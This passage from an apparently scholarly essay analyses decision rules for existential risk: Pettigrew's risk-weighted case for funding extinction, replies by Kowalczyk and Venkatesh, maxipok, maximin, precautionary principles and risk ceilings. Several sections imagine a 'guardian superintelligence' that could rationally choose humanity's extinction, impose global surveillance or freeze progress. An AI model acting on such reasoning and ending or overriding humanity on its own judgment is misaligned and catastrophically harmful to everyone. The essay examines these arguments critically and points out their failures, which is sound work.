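| Middling | Humanity has a long mediocre future or a shorter happy one | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
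| Extinction | Humanity dies out within a century, after mediocre lives | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long miserable | Ten billion people at a time live in almost constant suffering for a billion years | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can keep a large sum of money, give it to the Happy Future Fund, which reduces the risk of extinction, or give it to the Quiet End Foundation, which works for a peaceful and painless end to humanity. Each charity changes the probability of extinction by the same small amount, and the probabilities of the other three futures rise or fall in proportion.

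Both the 2022 draft and the published paper describe this small amount in words as one in ten thousand but write it as 1/10⁵, which is one in 100,000. Only the second figure fits Pettigrew's results. The happy future contributes 10¹⁴ to expected value, the miserable one subtracts 10¹², and the middling one adds 10¹¹. The Happy Future Fund raises all three probabilities by about one part in 100,000, so it adds about a billion units, as Pettigrew says. A shift of one part in ten thousand would add ten billion but would not change the ranking of the options.

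The Quiet End Foundation reduces expected value by about a billion units. For comparison, Pettigrew estimates that saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add only about 7,000 years of life. An expected-value maximizer therefore gives to the Happy Future Fund.

### How mild caution reverses the ranking

With the risk function r(p) = pᵏ, the weight of the best future is its probability raised to the power k, and the weight of the worst future is about k times its probability. Caution therefore greatly reduces the weight of the best future but only slightly increases that of the worst. The figures below come from putting Pettigrew's numbers into Buchak's formula.

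| k | Weight of the happy future (per 10 million) | Weight of the miserable future (per 10 million) | Change in REU from giving to the Happy Future Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | +1 billion |
| 1.2 | 10 | 1.2 | +110 million |
| 1.4 | 1 | 1.4 | +1.4 million |
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 | −8.9 million |
| 2 | 0.001 | 2 | −18 million |

When the fund raises both probabilities by one part in 100,000, the weight of the miserable future grows by one part in 100,000, but the weight of the happy future grows by k parts in 100,000. If we ignore the middling future, the fund is worthwhile as long as (1/100,000)ᵏ is greater than 1/10,000,000, or k is below 1.4. Including the middling future raises this threshold to about 1.41, above which the fund is no longer worthwhile. Pettigrew claims this result only for k above 1.5, so it holds a little more widely than he says.

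A k of 1.41 reflects far less caution than Buchak's limit of about 2.58. Someone with k = 1.41 is indifferent between 38 happy lives for certain and a coin toss between 100 and none.

However, the reversal depends on more than a person's attitude to coin tosses. Someone with the risk function r(p) = 0.3p + 0.7p² values the same coin toss at 32.5 lives, so they are slightly more cautious about it than someone with k = 1.6. But they weight the happy future at 30 per 10 million and the miserable one at 1.7 per 10 million, so they still prefer the Happy Future Fund, by about 290 million units.

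The two functions differ in how they treat tiny chances. With Pettigrew's probabilities, the ranking reverses only if a small increase in probability matters about a hundred times more near certainty than near zero. Power functions have this property because they are almost flat near zero. Pettigrew cites experiments showing that most people are fairly risk-averse. But many cautious people buy lottery tickets, so aversion to ordinary gambles doesn't establish that people would almost ignore a one in 100,000 chance of an immensely good future.

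### How bad and how likely the miserable future is

Pettigrew assumes that the worst pain is as bad as the greatest pleasure is good. One could reply that a happy future also contains great art, science and philosophy, which have value beyond the pleasure they give, while a miserable future contains nothing comparably bad. Pettigrew agrees that this could restore the usual ranking if such goods were valuable enough. He reads from his graphs that the happy future would have to be about 2.5 times as good at k = 1.5 and about 8 times as good at k = 1.6, though direct calculation gives 2.9 and 9. At k = 2, it would have to be about 900 times as good.

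He is less convinced by the idea that humanity's existence is good in itself. In his view, people are valuable because of what they can do, such as loving each other and creating things, and in the miserable future they never do these things. Counting people's wish that humanity should survive doesn't help the case for survival either, because they want a future that is good on balance. Including animals or conscious machines adds beings who could suffer as well as flourish, and the number of farm animals living badly has grown enormously while human lives have improved.

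The assumption can also fail in the other direction if, as some people think, extreme suffering is much worse than extreme happiness is good. If the miserable future is more than about 100 times as bad as the happy one is good, expected value favours the Quiet End Foundation. A guardian that maximizes expected value would then reach Pettigrew's conclusion without being risk averse.

The value assigned to the middling future is much more questionable. It is 10¹¹, equivalent to ten billion people living wonderful lives for only ten years, even though humanity survives for a billion years in some versions of that future. If it were equivalent to a little over a century of such lives for the same population, no k within Buchak's limit would reverse the ranking. Pettigrew assumes the same average quality of life in valuing extinction within a century at 10⁴. Everyone's lives over the next hundred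 years would then be worth 10,000 wonderful years in total, or one for every million people alive, which requires happiness and misery to cancel out almost exactly. A defender could choose other numbers, but if the middling future is worth more, the miserable one must be more probable for the argument to work.

The probability of the miserable future matters for the same reason. Pettigrew shows that his conclusion holds under large changes in the probability of extinction, including Ord's estimate of one in six. But if the probability of the miserable future is one in 100 million, k must be about 1.94 to reverse the ranking. At one in a billion, no reasonable k is enough, because the near-certain middling future outweighs the chance of misery. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish between these probabilities.

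### Reducing the risk of misery directly

Pettigrew's charities change the chance of survival, and the probabilities of the happy and miserable futures rise or fall together. He considers what would happen if both charities also improved the odds among the futures in which humanity survives, making the happy future about twice as likely and the miserable one about n times less likely. At k = 1.5, the Quiet End Foundation loses its lead almost immediately as n increases. At k = 1.7, it keeps the lead until n is nearly 5, and at k = 2 it is still ahead when n is 9.

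In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) compare hastening extinction with making the improvement by itself, which this test doesn't do because both charities bring the same improvement. They suggest working directly against the things that could make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism, war and factory farming. If two efforts reduce the probability of the miserable future equally, but one makes better futures more likely and the other makes extinction more likely, everyone should prefer the first, whatever their attitude to risk.

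In Pettigrew's own model, moving probability from the miserable future to the middling one does far more good than making extinction more likely by the same amount. With k = 1.5, the Quiet End Foundation raises REU by 8.9 million units by making extinction more likely by one in 100,000. Moving a probability of 0.6 in a trillion from the miserable future to the middling one would raise REU as much, though the foundation's shift is about 17 million times as large. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh acknowledge the possible reply that threats such as totalitarianism are hard to eliminate and may return, while extinction removes them permanently. But this reply is weak, at least with these numbers, because a direct effort needs to achieve so little to match the foundation.

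Trying to end humanity could also make misery more likely. Les Knight, who founded the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, concedes that his movement can't succeed because it would need everyone to comply without any accidents. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh therefore expect that any effective attempt would involve things such as war, a ruined climate or reckless development of advanced AI. Each could leave survivors in a worse world instead of killing everyone. By the same arithmetic, the Quiet End Foundation's work would do more harm than good if it added more than 0.6 in a trillion to the chance of the miserable future.

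Kowalczyk and Venkatesh show that Buchak's theory can recommend that a cautious planner choose extinction now rather than wait, even though waiting could let it learn more about the future or gain the power to prevent suffering elsewhere. In their example, two inhabited planets will either both become dystopias (30%) or both become utopias (70%). A utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and an extinct planet 0. With r(p) = p², leaving one planet alone is worth −2, so the planner prefers extinction for each.

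The planner can end civilization on its own planet now or wait to see whether it becomes possible to reach the other planet. There is a 50% chance that it will.

- If it acts now, the other planet remains a gamble worth −2.
- If it waits, there is a 15% chance that the other planet becomes a dystopia, a 50% chance that the planner makes it extinct, and a 35% chance that it becomes a utopia. This is worth −15.5.

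The planner prefers not to wait, even though waiting gives it a chance to prevent a gamble that it considers unacceptable. The chance of reaching the other planet lowers the weight of the dystopia from 0.51 to 0.28, but it lowers the weight of the utopia more, from 0.49 to 0.12. The same difficulty arises with the research programme that a risk-avoidant guardian forbids because it expects to use the results. A planner that could resolve never to use its new power would neither gain nor lose by waiting.

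Kowalczyk and Venkatesh conclude that avoiding great risks differs from avoiding great suffering. Someone who simply wanted to reduce suffering would have a reason to stay alive and help the other planet.

### Whether morality requires caution

The argument so far applies only to people who are cautious themselves, but Pettigrew has a second argument for everyone else. He imagines eight roped hikers who reach a dangerous section of a mountain, where the leader has to decide whether to continue or go down without consulting the others. All eight agree on the odds and on how much they value reaching the summit and avoiding injury, but three are cautious enough to want to go down. Pettigrew thinks the leader should take everyone down, even though five would continue. He infers that when a choice could harm people, we should combine their attitudes to risk and give more weight to the cautious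 ones. On this view, even a risk-neutral donor should choose cautiously, since most people are risk-averse.

He doesn't give the most cautious person a veto. For example, he thinks a government may build nuclear power stations even if some people reasonably consider them too dangerous. As an illustration, he suggests taking a weighted average of everyone's risk functions, but he leaves the exact weights open.

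This kind of average undermines his conclusion. Suppose that risk-neutral people receive 2% of the total weight and everyone else has k = 2. The risk-neutral people alone contribute a weight of 2 per 10 million to the happy future, about as much as the whole group gives the miserable one. With the middling future's contribution added, this is enough for the group to prefer the Happy Future Fund. The group would prefer the Quiet End Foundation only if risk-neutral people received almost no weight or if we combined the attitudes in some other way.

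Kowalczyk and Venkatesh question whether other people's attitudes to risk should count, except when we act as someone's elected representative or legal proxy. If these attitudes are only personal judgements about how to pursue one's goals, we can't infer from them what is good for the person. If they do reflect the person's interests, the following policies for Ann and Bob illustrate a different problem.

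| | 1% chance | 1% chance | 98% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy: Ann | Small benefit | Small benefit | Small benefit |
| First policy: Bob | Large benefit | Nothing | Nothing |
| Second policy: Ann | Large benefit | Nothing | Small benefit |
| Second policy: Bob | Small benefit | Small benefit | Nothing |

Suppose that Ann and Bob both have the common Allais preferences. With r(p) = p², they do if the large benefit is worth between 4 and 200 times as much as the small one. Both then prefer the first policy, which guarantees Ann the small benefit and gives Bob a 1% chance of the large one. But under either policy, there is a 1% chance that one person gets the large benefit and the other the small one, and a 99% chance that one gets the small benefit and the other nothing. An impartial planner therefore has no reason to prefer either policy, although the first is supposedly better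 for both people.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think the best response is to deny that preferences about risk show what is in a person's interest. They admit that one could instead give up this kind of impartiality. Their example therefore weakens Pettigrew's second argument without refuting it, and it doesn't affect his first, which relies on the donor's own caution.

They also offer another explanation of the hiking case, which is that the leader may have a duty not to expose people to serious risks of harm without their consent. Such a duty would also explain why a doctor may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a consenting patient, even without knowing how cautious the patient is. Pettigrew's principle seems to forbid the operation. The duty would count strongly against the Quiet End Foundation, since almost nobody has consented to extinction.

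A separate objection to using future people's attitudes is that our choices affect who will exist and how cautious they will be.

### What a guardian should count as a catastrophe

Pettigrew's donor can change the probability of extinction only slightly, but a guardian superintelligence might be able to cause extinction with certainty. With k = 1.5, the present outlook in his model has an REU of about −1.1 trillion, compared with 10,000 for certain extinction. A guardian with these beliefs and values would accept any probability of extinction, so its threshold would be 100%. The same holds for any k above about 1.38, slightly below the 1.41 at which the donor switches charities.

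The difficulty of ending humanity without war or suffering gives less protection here, because a guardian might be able to do it painlessly. The case for reducing misery directly becomes stronger, since a guardian that can prevent extinction can presumably prevent many dystopias too. At k = 1.5, the guardian would prefer survival to certain extinction if it could cut the probability of the miserable future from one in 10 million to about one in 36 million. It can't easily remove the risk that its own rule becomes the dystopia, which is Bostrom's main worry about a singleton.

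A guardian who uses a threshold for extinction alone can also choose badly in less extreme cases. Suppose a good future is worth 1, extinction 0 and permanent tyranny −D, and the guardian is considering strict surveillance of all biological research.

| | Probability of extinction | Probability of permanent tyranny | Total probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without surveillance | 2% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
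| With surveillance | 1% | 0.3% | 1.3% |

A guardian must introduce the surveillance if the threshold is 1% for extinction alone or 1.5% for all existential catastrophes together. But the surveillance has a lower expected value than doing nothing if tyranny is more than four times as bad as a good future is good (D > 4).

Risk weighting barely changes this result. With r(p) = p², or even at Buchak's limit, the guardian rejects the surveillance if D exceeds about 3.9. When a good future is very likely, the risk function raises the weight of extinction and tyranny by nearly the same factor, so the trade-off between them depends almost entirely on how bad each one is. Pettigrew's reversal is possible because the happy future in his case is very improbable.

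One remedy is to weight each kind of catastrophe by the loss it causes. Compared with a good future, extinction loses 1 and tyranny loses 1 + D. If D is 4, a 1% risk of tyranny uses up as much of the guardian's risk budget as a 5% risk of extinction. A permanent stagnation worth 0.4 would lose only 0.6, so it would count for less than extinction. Extinction may also need subdividing. *Questioning the Value of Extinction Risk Reduction*, a forum essay, argues that the value of preventing extinction depends on how humanity would go extinct and could be negative in expectation.

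These weights make the threshold more accurate, but they also allow the guardian to conclude that humanity would be better off extinct. In Pettigrew's model, a guardian that can choose extinction protects humanity if its k is 1.37 and ends it if its k is 1.39. Either way, it relies on a one in 10 million estimate that nobody could check. If the guardian wrongly protects humanity, it can usually change course later, but it can't undo an extinction. The two-planet example shows that a risk-avoidant guardian won't necessarily value keeping its options open, so its designers would need to prohibit deliberate extinction separately.

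## Maxipok and other safety-first rules

Under nearly every attitude to risk in the earlier sections, a large enough gain justifies at least a little extra risk of catastrophe. Safety-first rules forbid or limit such trades. The best known for existential risk is maxipok, short for "maximize the probability of an OK outcome".

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) introduced maxipok and counted any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe as OK. Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb for people acting out of concern for humanity as a whole, and acknowledged that they have other moral aims too. He thought it would help them set priorities, because existential risks don't yet make anyone suffer and reducing them is less satisfying than other good works. The 2013 journal version of *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* goes further, arguing that maxipok can make reducing existential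 risk a "strongly action-guiding principle" for utilitarians.

### The astronomical waste argument

The main argument for the rule comes from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which begins with an apparent case for speeding up technology. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives a second. Speeding up technology by one second would then seem to do more good than almost any other project.

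Delaying space colonization loses only a small share of the future's value. If humanity could use the supercluster for a billion years, a ten-year delay would lose a hundred-millionth of the total, while an existential catastrophe would lose nearly all of it. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of "over 10 million years", and that utilitarians should minimize existential risk.

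The figure is correct under his assumptions. If value builds up evenly over time, raising the chance of survival from 99% to 100% is worth losing 1% of the available time, or 10 million years out of a billion. Galaxies last for billions of years, so the true figure would be larger.

Bostrom's conclusion also assumes that a year of good life counts almost equally whenever it happens. He thinks the conclusion survives some discounting of the future, but the rate has to be tiny. At the 2% a year in Jones's main calculations, the same one-percentage-point cut in risk is worth a delay of only six months. At 0.02% a year, it is worth 50 years.

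The other assumption is that waiting is safe. If humanity faces a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year while it waits, a delay of about a century cancels the percentage-point reduction in risk. Even at 1 in 870,000 a year, the upper bound on natural risk cited earlier, a delay of about 8,700 years would cancel it. A guardian can't treat a delay of millions of years as a minor loss unless it makes the waiting period extraordinarily safe.

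Bostrom also says that the conclusion changes for people who count only those already alive. They have to weigh the risk that people alive today die in a catastrophe against the risk that they die of old age before the benefits arrive, which is the trade-off in his 2026 models.

### Expected value with an added premise

If catastrophe is worth 0, the expected value of any option is P × K, where P is the probability of an OK outcome and K is the average value of the option's possible OK outcomes. If K is the same for every option, the option with the highest P has the highest expected value. Maxipok is therefore expected-value maximization plus the premise that all OK outcomes are about equally good. The astronomical waste argument supports this premise for short delays, since they barely change K.

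In the standard gamble, the chance of an OK outcome is 1 − b if the guardian refuses and 1 − δ if it accepts. A guardian following maxipok accepts only if δ is no greater than b, so

δ\* = b.

This threshold doesn't depend on G, the size of the prize. The table compares it with the expected-value threshold, 1 − (1 − b)/G, when the baseline risk b is 10%. A G below 1 represents a safety measure that makes the future worse.

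| G | Expected-value threshold | Maxipok threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5.3% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 1.01 | 10.9% | 10% |
| 1.1 | 18.2% | 10% |
| 2 | 55% | 10% |

The two rules agree when G = 1. When the gamble would double the value of the future, an expected-value maximizer accepts a total risk of up to 55%, while a maxipok guardian accepts no more than the 10% it already faces. When a safety measure would reduce the future's value by 5%, the maxipok guardian adopts it if it lowers the risk at all, while the expected-value maximizer adopts it only if the risk falls below 5.3%.

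Maxipok doesn't come from risk aversion, although its low thresholds for large prizes make it look as if it does. If every outcome is either a catastrophe worth 0 or an OK outcome worth 1, a risk-neutral guardian and a risk-avoidant one both prefer whichever option makes the OK outcome more likely, because the options differ only in their probabilities. People with very different attitudes to risk can therefore agree on maxipok if they also agree that OK outcomes are about equally good.

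### Why maxipok does not require zero risk

Under maxipok, the guardian chooses the available option with the lowest risk of catastrophe, however high that risk is. If refusing a gamble carries a 30% risk of catastrophe and accepting it carries 29%, the guardian accepts.

Bostrom applied this reasoning in 2002 to superintelligence and to nanotechnology, by which he meant tiny self-replicating machines that could destroy the biosphere. He thought it better to build superintelligence first, because people will have to face its dangers at some point anyway and it could help them control nanotechnology. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Suppose that superintelligence carries a 10% risk whenever people build it, and that nanotechnology carries a 10% risk without a superintelligence's help and 2% with it. The total risk is then 11.8% if superintelligence comes first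 and 19% if nanotechnology does. A guardian following maxipok would build superintelligence first, even though that order begins with a 10% chance of catastrophe.

The same comparison can justify drastic action. Bostrom describes a case in which some countries refuse to regulate machines that would let any small group destroy the biosphere. He thinks other countries should try persuasion and pressure first, then use force if all else fails, because the alternative is probably the end of humanity. He adds that they should use no more force than they need and perhaps compensate the people of the country they attack.

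Maxipok can also be far stricter than any numerical limit. If a technology offers large benefits but does nothing to reduce existential risk, then δ is greater than b, so the guardian must forbid it even if it adds only a one-in-a-trillion chance of catastrophe.

### Stagnation as a catastrophe

What maxipok requires depends on which outcomes count as OK. Bostrom's 2002 paper gives an earlier version of his four classes of existential catastrophe, partly named after T. S. Eliot's line "not with a bang but a whimper". A bang is sudden extinction. A crunch is permanent stagnation, in which people never reach what Bostrom calls posthumanity, a society of beings with far greater abilities and longer lives than ours. A shriek is a badly flawed posthumanity, such as one in which a single mind copied onto a computer takes over and arranges the world to suit itself. A whimper is the slow ruin of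 an advanced civilization, which could happen if people who spent resources on play or art always lost out to people who didn't.

One of Bostrom's examples of a crunch is a world government, formed by a religious or ecological movement, that uses advanced surveillance to stay in power and stops technological progress forever. In a footnote, he considers a badly programmed superintelligence that holds humanity back indefinitely. He would classify this as a shriek unless the machine were too limited to count as a form of posthumanity itself.

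A guardian that permanently banned every dangerous technology would prevent some existential catastrophes but cause another, so under maxipok its policy would have no chance of an OK outcome. A temporary ban could still lead to an OK outcome, but the guardian must count the chance that it becomes permanent. Suppose that freezing technology for a century would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 1%. If there is a 15% chance that the freeze never ends, the total risk of existential catastrophe is about 16%, so the freeze is worse than doing nothing. It is worthwhile only if the chance that it never ends is below about 9%.

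In 2002, Bostrom thought crunches were much less likely than bangs, but said they would deserve a closer look if progress slowed substantially. A guardian powerful enough to stop progress everywhere would be a good reason to re-examine the risk of crunches.

Counting stagnation as a catastrophe protects people from an overcautious guardian, but it can also make the guardian reckless. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) describe a "common-sense utopia" in which 100 billion people at a time live free, very happy lives in peace, with nature restored. They think no possible future is good enough to justify trading this utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. But 100 billion people is a trillionth of the 10²³ that Bostrom thinks the supercluster could hold. If humanity could never grow beyond that number, it would lose almost all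 of its potential, which seems to fit his definition of existential catastrophe.

A maxipok guardian using that definition would take the gamble. Refusing guarantees a catastrophe, so b is 100% and any smaller δ is acceptable. An expected-value maximizer who counted every life equally would also take it, but would refuse if the chance of success fell below one in a trillion, while the maxipok guardian would accept any chance, however small. The guardian could avoid this result by counting the utopia as OK, but then it would have no reason to let humanity grow further if growth added any risk.

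The definition can also make the guardian impatient. Bostrom notes that if a desirable future must include most people now alive, then a smooth transition to an excellent future 80 years from now would be a shriek, because nearly all of them would be dead. On this view, the roughly 150,000 deaths a day at the time he wrote were already part of a possible existential catastrophe. A guardian that accepted this view would rush to extend lives, while one following the same rule with a different definition could wait for thousands of years.

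### Tiny reductions in risk

Even if everyone agrees on what counts as OK, maxipok ranks any reduction in risk, however small, above any gain among OK outcomes. Suppose that a cure for most diseases of old age would make the future 1% better but add a one in a billion chance of catastrophe. An expected-value maximizer would allow the cure, because its expected benefit is about ten million times its expected harm, but a maxipok guardian would forbid it.

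A defender can reply that maxipok assumes OK outcomes are about equally good, so nobody should apply it to such cases. That is right, but the assumption is narrow. If two options have survival chances of 98% and 99%, maxipok agrees with expected value unless the riskier option would lead to a future more than about 1% better. If the chances differ by one in a billion, a future about a billionth better is enough to make maxipok and expected value disagree. Maxipok is therefore a good guide to choices that greatly change the risk of catastrophe, but not to the ordinary policies that would take up most of a guardian's time.

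Applied strictly, it would also make ordinary decisions depend on guesswork. A new medicine might slightly reduce existential risk by making societies richer and more stable, or slightly increase it by speeding up dangerous research. The guardian would have to permit or forbid the medicine based on which effect was larger, even if both were too small to measure.

The guardian could instead ignore differences in risk that are too small to estimate, and choose on other grounds. But those small risks would add up over thousands of projects, so it would need to limit the sum of the risks it ignored, and that rule would no longer be maxipok.

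Maxipok also gives no weight to disasters from which humanity recovers. Bostrom wrote that even the worst wars and plagues of the past are "mere ripples" from the perspective of humanity as a whole. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter in the existential risk book *Calamity Theory*, criticizes this as callous and argues that it sets the bar for concern too high to be useful. Bostrom does say that a disaster humanity can survive may still be unacceptable, and that preventing existential catastrophe isn't the only moral aim. But without a separate rule against causing such disasters, a maxipok guardian would start a war that killed a billion people if this reduced existential risk by one in a million. Expected-value maximization gives the same answer if the future could contain 10²³ people at a time, because a millionth of that future contains far more than a billion lives.

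### Are futures all-or-nothing?

MacAskill and Assadi argue that maxipok is wrong even about some of the largest decisions. In their main example, terrorists could use advanced biological weapons to kill everyone, and governments can form a strong world government to stop them. This would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0%, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5% worse at all times.

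They separate the effect of an action into two parts. If the present course has a survival chance P₀ and an average value K₀ given survival, and the action changes these to P₁ and K₁, the change in expected value is

(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀).

They call the first term the existential impact and the second the trajectory impact. For the world government, with K₀ = 1, the existential impact is +0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05, so the future loses 4% of its possible value. A maxipok guardian would still create the government, because it considers only the existential impact. If the risk of extinction were 10% instead of 1%, creating the government would be right under both rules.

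A guardian faces this kind of choice more often than a donor or a single state does. It can enforce rules everywhere and for a very long time, so most of its safety measures could have a trajectory impact.

Maxipok remains a good guide if the second term is always small compared with the first. A premise that MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy would guarantee this. It holds that nearly all likely futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and that nothing we do can produce one in between. They credit a version of it to Bostrom, who wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. They consider three arguments for Dichotomy and find none convincing.

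One argument for maxipok is that any civilization above some level of decency will gradually improve until it is close to the best possible. Bostrom has suggested this, and some economic reasoning supports it. People soon have enough for themselves, so very rich people with even a weak wish to do good might spend nearly all their extra wealth on doing good. MacAskill and Assadi reply that people can be wrong about what is good, and might spend their fortunes on endless temples to a favourite god. An immortal dictator might understand what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing moral arguments that could change their mind.

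Another possible argument for maxipok is that value has a ceiling that most surviving civilizations would nearly reach. The ceiling would have to be well above what the world has now, or there would be little to gain from survival. But badness may have no such limit. A world of extreme suffering seems about ten times worse if it contains ten times as many victims. If a happy civilization in one star system comes near the ceiling, and about 10²² star systems are within reach, the worst possible future could be more than 10²² times as bad as the best is good. Even a tiny chance of that future would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. The argument would then favour extinction, which maxipok always ranks last.

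The last argument is that the best use of resources may be so much better than any other that every future without it is comparatively worthless. MacAskill and Assadi set the threshold at a thousand times better than typical uses and say they don't know whether any use meets it. Some evidence suggests that the best experiences are far better than ordinary ones. In one survey, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But most people would probably prefer ten years as good as the best moments of their lives to a one in a thousand chance of ten years of the best possible experience, which suggests a smaller gap.

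MacAskill and Assadi also raise an objection that holds even if the previous argument succeeds. Different groups may control different parts of space. If one group uses half the resources in the best possible way and the others waste theirs, the future has about half its possible value. Giving better-motivated groups a slightly larger share would then improve the future slightly, without preventing anything as drastic as an existential catastrophe.

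A defender of maxipok might accept all this and still claim that only a catastrophe has lasting effects, since dictatorships fall and values change. MacAskill and Assadi think this century is at least as likely to permanently fix some values or institutions as it is to see human extinction. An advanced AI that enforces a constitution could copy itself exactly, store backups and check that its goals had not changed. Distances between stars may also make settled systems easy to defend, so the first division of space could last. Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, had already argued that the vast size of the future is a reason to care about everything that affects its long-term potential, not only existential risk.

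### Maxipok as a heuristic

In the forum discussion *Against Maxipok*, one reader objected that a rule of thumb can't be false. The reader argued that it should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might follow, and that a single failure doesn't settle this. The reader thought MacAskill and Assadi had refuted a stronger claim, that nearly everyone pursuing the impartial good should make maxipok their guiding principle, but had not shown that their broader aim of improving long-lasting institutions would work better in practice.

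The same reader proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most changes that would permanently move humanity away from the best futures might leave it with less than a tenth of the value it could have had. These changes would count as existential catastrophes, so preventing them would already fall under maxipok. This seems plausible for some changes, such as a permanent dictatorship, but it doesn't help with the world government example, in which 95% of the value remains.

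Another reader argued that dividing space among a huge number of groups would support maxipok, because good and bad territories would average out, the average would be hard to influence, and the main task would be to survive until the division. This argument is reasonable for a donor trying to influence a few of those groups, but weaker for a guardian, which could change the average by setting rules for all the territories at once.

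The most practical defence of maxipok is that people can agree on it more easily than on a complete picture of a good future. One participant said that the United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world, but would struggle to agree on which values to make permanent. But the agreement wouldn't cover everything Bostrom calls a catastrophe. Nearly everyone wants to prevent extinction, while a society that one government regards as permanently stagnant or unjust might be another's ideal.

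### Maximin

People sometimes confuse maxipok with maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst outcome, but maxipok depends entirely on probabilities, which maximin ignores.

Every option might end in extinction, so maximin can't choose between them if all extinctions are equally bad. Bostrom points out that if the time before extinction also counts, maximin favours whatever is most enjoyable assuming the end is near, which implies that we should "all start partying as if there were no tomorrow".

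Suppose that spending a tenth of the world's income on safety would cut existential risk from 20% to 5%. In the worst case, humanity goes extinct tomorrow despite the spending, and people have given up some comfort for nothing. A maximin guardian therefore refuses to spend the money, but a maxipok guardian spends it.

Maximin also gives a worse answer than maxipok when a future could be worse than extinction. If there is any chance of a permanent dystopia, certain extinction has a better worst case, so a maximin guardian would end humanity. A maxipok guardian would never do so while an OK future was still possible. This gives maxipok an advantage over the risk-weighted guardian in the previous section, who might hasten extinction because of a one in 10 million chance of misery.

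But maxipok avoids that conclusion only by treating all catastrophes as equally bad. In the previous section's surveillance example, a guardian following maxipok would introduce the surveillance because it reduces the total risk of catastrophe, even if the tyranny it makes more likely would be a thousand times worse than extinction.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle has many versions. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage shouldn't use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection. Stronger versions require anyone who wants to introduce a new activity to show that it is safe. Bostrom accepts that a danger can be real for decision-making even if it later turns out to have been impossible. He thinks stronger versions,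 such as those about the burden of proof, can easily become too simple.

Unlike maxipok, strong versions of the precautionary principle treat a new activity differently from the existing situation. Suppose the baseline risk is 10% and a new technology would reduce the total to 6%, including 2 percentage points caused by the technology itself. A strong precautionary principle would have the guardian forbid the technology because nobody can show that it is safe, whereas maxipok would require the guardian to allow it because 6% is less than 10%. The precautionary principle is also broader, covering pollution, illness and other harms that fall far short of existential catastrophe.

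The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle leaves regulators with no permissible choice, because regulating and not regulating both carry risks. He defends a narrower principle for catastrophic harm, under which regulators should take very bad outcomes seriously even when they are improbable. When regulators can't assign probabilities to the outcomes, he thinks it can make sense to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, depending on how much they would give up by doing so.

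Maximin is more reasonable in this limited role, since it no longer requires anyone to ignore probabilities they have. But it gives a guardian little help with existential risk. If the guardian has even rough probabilities, the condition for using maximin isn't met. If the guardian has none, extinction is still a possible outcome of every policy, so maximin can't rank them. Buchak's alternative to the precautionary principle, which a later section covers, relies on caution about other people's risks rather than on a lack of probabilities.

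### A fixed risk ceiling

A guardian could also choose the option with the highest expected value among those whose risk of catastrophe is no more than a fixed ceiling, c. Ord's risk budget is a ceiling of this kind for all of future time. In the standard gamble, the guardian's threshold is the lower of c and the expected-value threshold. The table gives the thresholds for a gamble that would double the value of the future, with c set at 1%.

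| Baseline risk | Expected value | Maxipok | 1% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10% | 55% | 10% | 1% |
| 30% | 65% | 30% | 1% |

When the present is very safe, the ceiling allows gains that a maxipok guardian would refuse. With a baseline risk of 0.1%, a guardian who follows the ceiling may raise the risk to as much as 1% to double the value of the future. This guardian may also accept the cure that makes the future 1% better, because its added risk of one in a billion is well within the limit.

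The ceiling can rule out every option when the baseline risk is high. Suppose the baseline risk is 10%, a gamble would lower it to 5%, and the ceiling is below 5%. Taking the gamble and refusing it both exceed the ceiling, so the rule gives no answer unless its designers add a fallback. The obvious fallback is maxipok, which here means reducing the risk as far as possible until some option satisfies the ceiling, and only then considering other gains.

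The designers must also specify that the guardian maximizes expected value below the ceiling. If it instead chose the option with the best future assuming all goes well, it would ignore any risk under the ceiling and accept a 1% risk of extinction for an improvement of one part in a million. A guardian that maximizes expected value accepts risk only when the gain is worth it, and it has a reason to make the future safer even when the risk is already below the ceiling.

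The rule does not determine how high the ceiling should be. Compton's three in a million and Kent's 10⁻¹⁵ a year are both possible ceilings, and they differ by a factor of billions. Wilkinson's objection that fixed caps are too sensitive to tiny differences in probability applies to a ceiling of any size. Maxipok needs no such number, since the baseline risk sets its threshold. But as the baseline risk rises, a maxipok guardian will accept more risk, even from a gamble that offers little else, whereas a fixed ceiling stays the same.

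## How people's attitudes to catastrophe differ

The people a guardian protects would choose different risk ceilings. Some are more cautious, some have more to lose, and some think disaster is more likely. Psychologists and economists have studied all three differences, but mostly for accidents and diseases that threaten fewer than 1,000 people.

### Separate deaths and shared deaths

Suppose a disease threatens 100 people. Either each person has an independent 1% chance of dying, or there is a 1% chance that all 100 die and a 99% chance that nobody does. In both cases, each person has a 1% chance of dying and the expected number of deaths is one.

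| Number of deaths | Separate risks | Shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.6% | 99% |
| 1 | 37.0% | 0 |
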